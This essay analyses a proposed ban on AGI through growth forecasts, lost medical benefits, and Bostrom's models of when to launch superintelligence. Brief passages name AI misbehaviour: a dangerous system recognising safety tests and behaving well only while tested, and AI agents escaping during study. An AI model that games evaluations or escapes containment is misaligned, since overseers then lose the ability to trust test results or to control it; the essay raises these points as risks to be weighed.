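The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives a cautious estimate, which Shah and colleagues report as at most 0.9 per cent of extra American GDP over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI could help with by the share that firms would find worth automating, and then by the labour cost they would save. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same framework but estimates about 20 per cent over a decade. It uses larger time savings, taken from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, and assumes that AI is cheap enough for automation to pay. Neither estimate is about AGI, so much of the gain could still come under a ban that left ordinary AI alone.

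Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why even very capable AI might raise output slowly. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones that machines cannot do hold back the rest. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose s is one third, roughly the share that Jones and Tonetti assume for all mental work. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by just under a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it rises by half, and with σ at 0.75 it more than triples. Much of the disagreement about growth is over the value of σ and whether any tasks will always need people.

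Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still require human labour. The paper is preliminary, and its record of which tasks firms automated in the past comes from ChatGPT.

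Higher growth forecasts rely on AI that improves itself. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Better technology speeds up research in several fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive only if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

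The evidence on that condition is mixed. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, while Shah and colleagues cite 0.83 for computer chess. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that standard models assume research can be split among any number of researchers. If it can't, the acceleration would come later, though the essay still describes a technological explosion as likely.

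Most economists expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts for the United States that 69 economists made between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14 per cent chance to very rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots can do nearly all household and industrial work. Even in that case, their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent, against 2.5 per cent overall. The economy of 2050 would be a quarter larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. They were very unsure about growth in the rapid case, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. Their reasons for caution included slow adoption, ageing populations, and the time needed to build power stations and data centres.

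The highest growth forecasts also depend on the intelligence explosion that supporters of a ban most want to prevent. Rapid growth before that explosion would not show that people were safe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares growth scenarios, quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

### What firms have gained so far

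Companies already use AI heavily, but that does not guarantee more output. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This share does not measure how much more useful software the company produces. They also note that AI that does well on benchmarks may not make people more productive in real work.

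In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had sixteen experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours.

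Both studies tested much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so they provide little evidence of what today's agents can do. The explanation may still apply, because writing code faster helps a firm little if it then waits for someone to review the code, test it or find customers. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, firms could also keep finding uses for existing AI well into a pause.

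### Protection against other dangers

A superintelligence under human control might protect people from disasters unrelated to AI. It could detect outbreaks earlier, design vaccines, repair software before attackers found the flaws, and make clean energy cheaper. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 this century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together. If AI could remove most of the danger from pandemics, delaying it would leave humanity exposed for longer.

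The evidence for this benefit is thin. Chan and colleagues expect defenders to keep pace with attackers in computer security, where both can work at the speed of AI. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, so faster design would barely have shortened the eleven months that passed before American regulators authorised it.

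Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, sees a similar imbalance across the economy. Progress requires nearly every weak link to improve, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. The benefits of AI could therefore arrive more slowly than the dangers. A delay might then reduce the risk from pandemics at first, if governments used the time to build defences.

### What a ban would take away

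In principle, a ban gives up only the benefits that AGI or superintelligence alone could provide. Estimates of the benefits lost to a ban often also include those that existing AI already provides and those that permitted narrow AI could still provide.

| Benefit | Existing AI | Permitted narrow AI | Possibly only AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Protein structures; help with diagnosis | New drugs and vaccines for particular diseases | Decades of research in a few years; control of ageing |
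| Science | Some proofs; literature searches; candidate materials | Better models of cells, materials and weather | Independent research in every field |
| Growth | Help with coding, writing and teaching | Automation of particular jobs | Automation of nearly all work, including research |
| Protection | Finding software flaws | Detecting outbreaks; designing vaccines faster | Defences that people could not devise in time |

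Education shows how easily the benefits of existing AI can be mistaken for benefits of AGI. Shah and colleagues list education among the benefits of AGI, and cite an estimate that world GDP in 2100 would be 56 per cent higher if every child acquired basic skills. But their evidence that AI can teach includes an experiment in which GPT-4 helped people improve at mathematics problems. Even the MIRI draft would let people keep using GPT-4, so the ban would not prevent existing models from contributing whatever they can to that increase.

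How much narrow AI development could continue depends on the treaty. ControlAI's proposal would allow most of it. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could train AlphaFold 2 again without permission, since it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP by outside estimates. But two newer biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, used about 1 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both are above the draft's ceiling, so developers would need a special exception to train their successors. The draft's restrictions on research would also slow narrow AI, because specialised models often use methods developed for general ones. A strict treaty would therefore forgo some of the second kind of benefit as well as the third, though it might also free chips and researchers for medical work.

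### Lives lost per year of delay

A simple illustration shows what delay could cost if superintelligence succeeded in medicine. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths and has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. A year's delay then costs:

62 million × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 25 million lives

If permitted AI could deliver a quarter of that benefit, the loss would fall to about 19 million. These inputs are assumptions, and the most important is the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent. If it were only a tenth, the loss would be under 4 million.

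Clinical trials and slow adoption would spread the loss over time but not necessarily reduce it. Suppose treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, with the benefit growing by an equal amount each year. Starting a year late would mean about 0.9 million more deaths a year for 20 years, still 19 million in total. The total would be lower if ordinary medicine caught up in the meantime, or if governments used the pause to speed up trials and prepare hospitals.

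Unequal access would reduce the number of lives lost to a delay, because treatments save only the people who can get them. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, even though cheap drugs can cure it. Amodei is more confident that AI can invent cures than that it can overcome poverty and corruption. If a third of the expected benefit never reached patients, a year's delay would mean about 12 million lives lost instead of 19 million.

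The sum also gives every prevented death the same weight, whether the person gains six months or sixty years, and it leaves out illness and poverty that AI might relieve without saving a life. Its largest omission is that failure might kill everyone, which Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence takes into account. The sum counts the 20 per cent chance of failure only as a missed benefit.

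## Weighing delay against risk for people alive today

If superintelligence would cure diseases, delaying it would let people die who could have been saved, but rushing it could kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares how long people alive today could expect to live under each choice. An early launch often gives them the longer life expectancy, which surprised some of his readers because his earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject.

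Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made. A patient with severe heart disease could die on the operating table, but without the operation they will probably die within months. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease might kill them first. Everyone alive is in a similar position, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of them within a century, and superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

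The calculation uses the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and leaves future generations for later work. It also treats launching superintelligence as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone at once.

### Now or never

The simplest version offers two options, launching today or never. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, since people live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises expected lifespan when:

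(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, the same reasoning gives (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to one third.

The general formula also covers quality of life. With a constant yearly chance of death m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let m0 be that chance before launch and m1 after it, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, so launching is better when:

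x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case. Quality therefore affects the limit most if superintelligence extends life only modestly.

These limits are based on averages. At a risk of 96 per cent, expected lifespan after a launch is 56 years, which is better than 40. But that average comes from a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 96 per cent chance of dying today, which few people would call an improvement.

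### When to stop waiting

Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk falls exponentially at rate k, so that a starting risk of p0 becomes p0 × e^(−kt) after t years. Let p be the risk at a given moment, and suppose everyone waits a little longer, for a time dt. On average they live another dt years before the launch, and the chance of success rises by k × p × dt. Success is worth 1/m1 years to each person. But a fraction m0 × dt of them die while waiting, and each of those loses the (1 − p)/m1 years that an immediate launch would have offered on average. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

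1 + (k × p) / m1 > m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p shows that people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

The best wait is therefore (1/k) × ln(p0/p*), or zero if the risk is already below p*. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the results are:

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Risk at which to launch (p*) | Best wait |
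|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

At the slowest rate, a year of research lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. At the fastest rate, most of the work is finished within five years. The longest waits come at rates between these two, or when the starting risk is very high. In the middle row, about a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch and the rest would face a 19 per cent risk, but expected lifespan would rise from 700 years to about 900.

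Appendix A of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the same formula. The paper's table of waiting times expresses progress as a percentage per year, so a 10 per cent yearly fall in risk corresponds to k ≈ 0.105 and a 50 per cent fall to k ≈ 0.69. The formula then gives waits of 9.4 and 3.9 years, which match the table. The table's entry for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year looks like a misprint. It is 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 per cent risk, but the formula gives 31.4.

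The rule is much less favourable to delay at the 10 per cent risk on which MIRI's drafters base their case. Launching immediately would then be best unless research cut the risk by about a fifth each year. Nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk, and doing so would be hard while researchers' estimates of the risk itself range from below 1 per cent to above 25 per cent.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

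In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the now-or-never choice from 97 to 44 per cent. The stopping rule adds the discount rate to m0 + k, so people wait until the risk is lower.

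Bostrom also considers caution about gambling with one's life. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. He represents this with a standard formula for the value of x years of life:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The higher γ is, the faster the value of each extra year of life declines. He uses γ = 0.26, from research on how people value length of life. This change alone lowers the now-or-never limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

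The table shows the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
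| Risk aversion (γ = 0.26) | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety research is fast, the optimal delay is three or four years, whatever one assumes about discounting or caution. If it is slow, the optimal delay ranges from zero to 29 years, so the model gives little guidance in that case. Even the cautious person in the last row would launch at a risk of 21 per cent if the risk were falling by 10 per cent a year. The studies on which γ is based concerned lives of ordinary length, and it is unclear whether people would value a thousand extra years in the same way.

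Even a very large improvement in quality of life after launch has a limited effect on the case for launching sooner, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting is best while the risk is above about 34 per cent, even if the outcome would be infinitely good.

Some of the longer waits depend on the model's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same yearly chance of death for as long as they wait, which lets a few people survive for centuries. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a 50 per cent risk that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 142 years. In reality, everyone alive today would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to never launching.

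### Reach AGI quickly, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to reduce the risk unevenly, not at the steady rate assumed so far. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. The easiest discoveries would probably come first, so progress would later slow.

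In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years and 2 per cent from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months or so after AGI arrives (0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52), and by less than a quarter of what is left over the following five years.

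With discounting, quality and caution set as in the last row of the table, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months for a starting risk of 20 per cent, 1.3 years for 50 per cent and five years for 95 per cent. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, at a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent they should skip the first five years and pause for 1.3 years once they have it. People die at the same rate before and after AGI arrives, but a year of research just after its arrival improves safety much more than a year of research before it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 per cent or more, there is no reason to hurry in this scenario.

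The result depends on the assumed rates, for which he offers plausible reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that AGI endangers nobody until its launch, but someone could steal a system under study, or the system could escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If studying AGI is itself dangerous, the risk of a catastrophe before launch offsets part of the gain in safety.

Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is available, for instance because of new biological weapons or a major war. In the five-year scenario with a 20 per cent starting risk, doubling the yearly death rate after AGI shortens the best pause from nine months to less than four. This calculation assumes that more advanced AI would remove the danger, so a longer pause means more deaths. If the danger came from the AGI under study, however, it would be a reason to delay building that AGI.

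### What safety tests add

With good tests, developers could launch if the results were good and keep working if they were bad, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom models this by supposing that the risk when AGI arrives is unknown but equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

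Ignoring the safety work between tests, one passed test lowers the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, and one failed test raises it to about 80. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers don't have to hold back a system that keeps passing, but the average risk at launch rises slightly.

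The calculation assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A dangerous system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass every time, and each pass would make its developers more confident, wrongly, that it was safe. The tests in the model are also too crude to separate a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They mainly identify systems that are obviously dangerous, so a treaty that relied on testing would need better tests.

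### What this means for a treaty

A treaty like MIRI's would stop work before AGI exists. On Bostrom's assumptions, that is when a year of waiting buys relatively little safety, and the halt would postpone the period of fastest progress. The delay might also last decades. People alive today could lose from it even if it eventually made superintelligence perfectly safe, because many of them would die first. The basic model, without discounting, shows how high the risk of launching today must be before a perfectly safe launch later is better for them:

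| Delay before a perfectly safe launch | Delay is better if today's risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 21% |
| 20 years | 38% |
| 40 years | 61% |
| 80 years | 84% |

In the model, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should accept a delay of at most a little over four years, even in exchange for complete safety. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster nearly certain, could accept the eighty years that their supporters mention. The model therefore does not refute them, but it is a problem for treaty supporters who argue that a 10 per cent risk is enough, because on the person-affecting view that risk justifies a short pause but not a halt of decades. A 3 per cent discount rate lowers the risk needed to justify an eighty-year delay to 44 per cent, but it hardly changes the longest acceptable delay at 10 per cent, so it helps these supporters only if they think the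 risk is much higher.

The treaty that best fits these results would take effect late and last for months or a few years. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, the two governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle. Without an agreement, a leading developer could pause only until a competitor caught up, and he thinks any current lead is a few months at most.

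Agreements take years, so states would probably have to negotiate such a treaty well before they needed it. They would also have to recognise when to start the pause. The model assumes that somebody knows when AGI has arrived and can still stop safely, but the case for halting now rests on the view that nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins. If that view is right, a pause planned for the last stage may come too late. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

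### Who should prefer an earlier launch

The best time to launch depends on how long a person would otherwise expect to live. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and k = 0.1, the best delay is 9.5 years for the average person, almost none for someone with ten years left, and about 13 years for someone with 60 years left, by which time the risk would have fallen to 14 per cent.

Bostrom concludes that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, if they consider only their own interests. People whose lives are poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that this holds in poor countries too. Their populations are younger, but life expectancy is so much lower that people there still have fewer years left on average.

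Prioritarianism, the view that policy should give extra weight to people who are worse off, would usually favour an earlier launch because the old, the ill and the poor would count for more. One could object that old people have already had their share of life. Bostrom answers with the example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years so far.

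Another view is that a life is complete at around 70 and further years add little. This would favour a considerably later launch, since very long lives would be worth less and the young would risk losing the years that matter most. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weak evidence of how much anyone would risk for a thousand years of life.

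### The 97 per cent figure

Readers who discussed the paper online objected strongly to the 97 per cent limit. One pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies has the same value as a certainty that 97 per cent of people die, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

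Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The figure shows only when expected lifespan rises, and his later models add considerations the first omits. He also argued that deliberately killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same.

The reply is fair to the paper, but it only partly answers the objection. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. In the comparable deal, about a third of humanity would be killed so that the others could live much longer. The later models are less extreme, but in them longer lives for some people can still outweigh the deaths of others.

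### How much depends on life extension

Several critics called the 1,400 years arbitrary, but the exact number matters little, because even a modest chance of an extremely long life is enough to dominate the calculation. If successful AI abolished death altogether, the stopping point for k = 0.1 would rise only from 19 to 20 per cent. If success had just a one-in-three chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the stopping point would be 18 per cent.

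The best wait is much longer if success would extend lives only modestly. If success raises life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years and the starting risk is again 50 per cent, the best wait for k = 0.1 is about 20 years, roughly double the earlier figure. For k = 0.01 it is 74 years, whereas the original assumptions favoured launching immediately. A longer wait would also be best for someone who saw little value in living past a normal age. The case for speed therefore depends on a real chance of lives many times longer than today's, and on people wanting such lives enough to risk their present ones.

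Critics also said that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a very safe launch might be reasonable, since most of them could expect to live to see it. In his five-year scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, a sharp fall in the death rate when AGI arrives lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

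He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models many rates of safety progress. In the online discussion he said that research on ageing had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to pause late, when more capable AI can help with medicine. Treaty supporters who want a long delay also have good reason to protect medical research, because the longer it helps people live, the less they lose by waiting.

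The result also depends on the assumption that failure means death, and changing that assumption could raise or lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a given risk of misalignment more tolerable. Some critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to an AI or to the few people who control it. A model in which the worst outcome is zero further years of life omits these, so people who take them seriously have reason to require a lower risk before launch.

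### What people want besides a long life

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, complains in *Full speed ahead!* mainly that Bostrom's analysis values people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he offers no survey evidence, but the health studies behind Bostrom's model do not settle the question either. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

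He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", because readers may remember that an early launch is often best, while Bostrom can tell critics that he was only exploring one moral view. Replying to a similar complaint online, Bostrom accepted that people might well misuse the paper in this way. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more complex view and was worth studying separately. The restriction appears in the paper's abstract and conclusion, and the title refers to "existing people".

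People also care about others. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who can wait longer, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He expects the two to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are alive now, not the wish to have children later or the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom says belongs in a separate analysis.

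That wish could change the answer considerably. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder's 2021 forerunner of Bostrom's model, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. One online critic considered what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and k = 0.1, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to 7 per cent. Their expected lifespan would be around 810 years, compared with 900 at the selfish optimum.

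## Weighing delay against risk when future generations count

On the impersonal view, people who will exist only if humanity survives also matter. Extinction would be far worse than the loss of eight billion lives, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Deaths from ageing during a delay would still be a loss, but humanity would survive. A long but temporary delay is therefore much easier to justify than in the previous section.

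### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run human minds, the loss rises to around 10²⁹ potential lives a second, based on Bostrom's assumptions that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain performs about 10¹⁷.

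Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible would have more reason to reduce the risk of extinction than to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion years. By the same arithmetic, an eighty-year ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one chance in 12 million.

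The argument assumes that creating good lives is valuable and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom said it could still hold if the future were discounted somewhat, but it fails if the discount compounds at a constant yearly rate. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today, so the billions of years after that hardly matter.

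People who see no value in creating extra lives would also reject the argument. The same essay noted that they should care about speed as well as safety, since rapid progress might save people alive now. Bostrom's 2026 paper on launch timing develops that remark and so does not contradict the earlier essay.

### When humanity should stop waiting

The risk of extinction from other causes limits how long it makes sense to wait for safer superintelligence, even though Bostrom's figures might suggest waiting until it is almost perfectly safe, however long that takes. In the meantime, humanity could die out from something like an engineered pandemic, which a successful superintelligence might have prevented.

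The stopping rule from the previous section gives the limit if b, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, takes the place of the yearly chance that an individual dies. If a successful launch would end the background risk completely, people should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to:

p* = b / (b + k)

With b at 0.1 per cent, a starting risk of 50 per cent, and k, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk, at 0.1, the stopping point is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. The risk takes 39 years to fall that far, whereas the best wait is 9.5 years when only present people count. Launching after 39 years gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of surviving both dangers, against 80 per cent after 9.5 years and 50 per cent today. But in the model, about three-fifths of the people now alive would die during those 39 years.

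The table shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly background risk | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 392 years | 62 years | 16 years |
| 0.1% | 170 years | 39 years | 11 years |
| 1% | None | 17 years | 6.5 years |
| Present people only | None | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |

If the background risk from other causes is 1 per cent and k, the speed of safety research, is 0.1, people should launch when the AI risk has fallen to 9 per cent. With the same background risk but slower research (k = 0.01), there is no reason to wait, because each year adds as much danger from other causes as it removes from AI. So counting future generations does not always favour delay.

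A background risk of 1 per cent a year is very high, since it means a 63 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is equivalent to about 0.03 per cent a year, so 0.1 per cent a year would correspond to about three dangers of that size. But the treaty itself could add to the background risk. If secret projects added a further 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the best wait in the main example would fall from 39 years to 16.

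The best wait depends less on whether superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely. If it removed only half, the best wait would rise from 39 years to 46. But if it removed none, launching could not make humanity safer, and the other benefits would be the only reasons to launch.

These results help treaty supporters who put the risk from AI at 10 per cent. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, they could accept a delay of 105 years in return for a perfectly safe launch, compared with just over four when only present people count. With a background risk of 1 per cent, they could accept only about ten and a half years.

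Binder's 2021 model reaches the same formula by maximising the chance that humanity survives to a safe future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises the model's rule as launching when safety improves at the same proportional rate as background risk accumulates. In symbols, k × p / (1 − p) = b, which rearranges to the stopping point above. Binder notes that selfish actors accept more risk, and this applies to governments too. If a government's own yearly chance of destruction were 1 per cent, it would want to launch at a risk of 9 per cent instead of 1. States that felt threatened would therefore find it hardest to keep to a treaty based on humanity's interest.

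### If nobody knows how fast safety research works

Regulators would have to choose a delay without knowing k. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what they could promise in that position. In the paper's main scenario, AI advances within 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, people have a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control. The regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1 per cent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up.

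Gan proposes that a company put all its computing power into safety research first and then follow its original development schedule. Because computing power keeps growing during the wait, the company later needs a smaller share of it for development and can use the rest for safety. Even at the lowest research productivity that lets the company keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not keep both promises under any plan.

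The scenario's numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. They imply that a company doing only safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months. That is roughly k = 2.9, and with a background risk of 0.1 per cent the stopping rule would then give a wait of about two and a half years instead of 39. The case for a halt of decades therefore holds only if safety research is slow, but not so slow that waiting achieves nothing.

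### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In the models so far, success brings a longer future. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones instead asks how much extinction risk people should accept for higher living standards. He adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, including people not yet born, and usually gives later years less weight.

The answers depend heavily on γ, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. (In the previous section, γ measured how quickly extra years of life lose value.) When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

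In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a yearly extinction risk δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v < 10%

At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the left side starts at 6 per cent, so people should use AI. As they get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to further growth, and they should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If γ is 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57 per cent, and the total chance of extinction is 4 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the left side starts at 12 per cent, so people should not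 use AI at all.

In the second model, people face a single risk, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, first for consumption gains alone and then for AI that also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
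| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth may not be worth much risk. With γ at 2, a year of life today has a value of 6, and a year with infinite consumption would have a value of 7. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent. A treaty whose only sacrifice was faster growth would therefore be easy to justify if the risk were 10 per cent, unless γ were close to 1.

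Longer lives do not lose value as people get richer, and if AI extends lives, giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk instead of lowering it. Jones lowered the annual discount on future welfare from 1 per cent to slightly below zero, before allowing for deaths. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no change in death rates, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from a larger population, since people go on having children at the same rate. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

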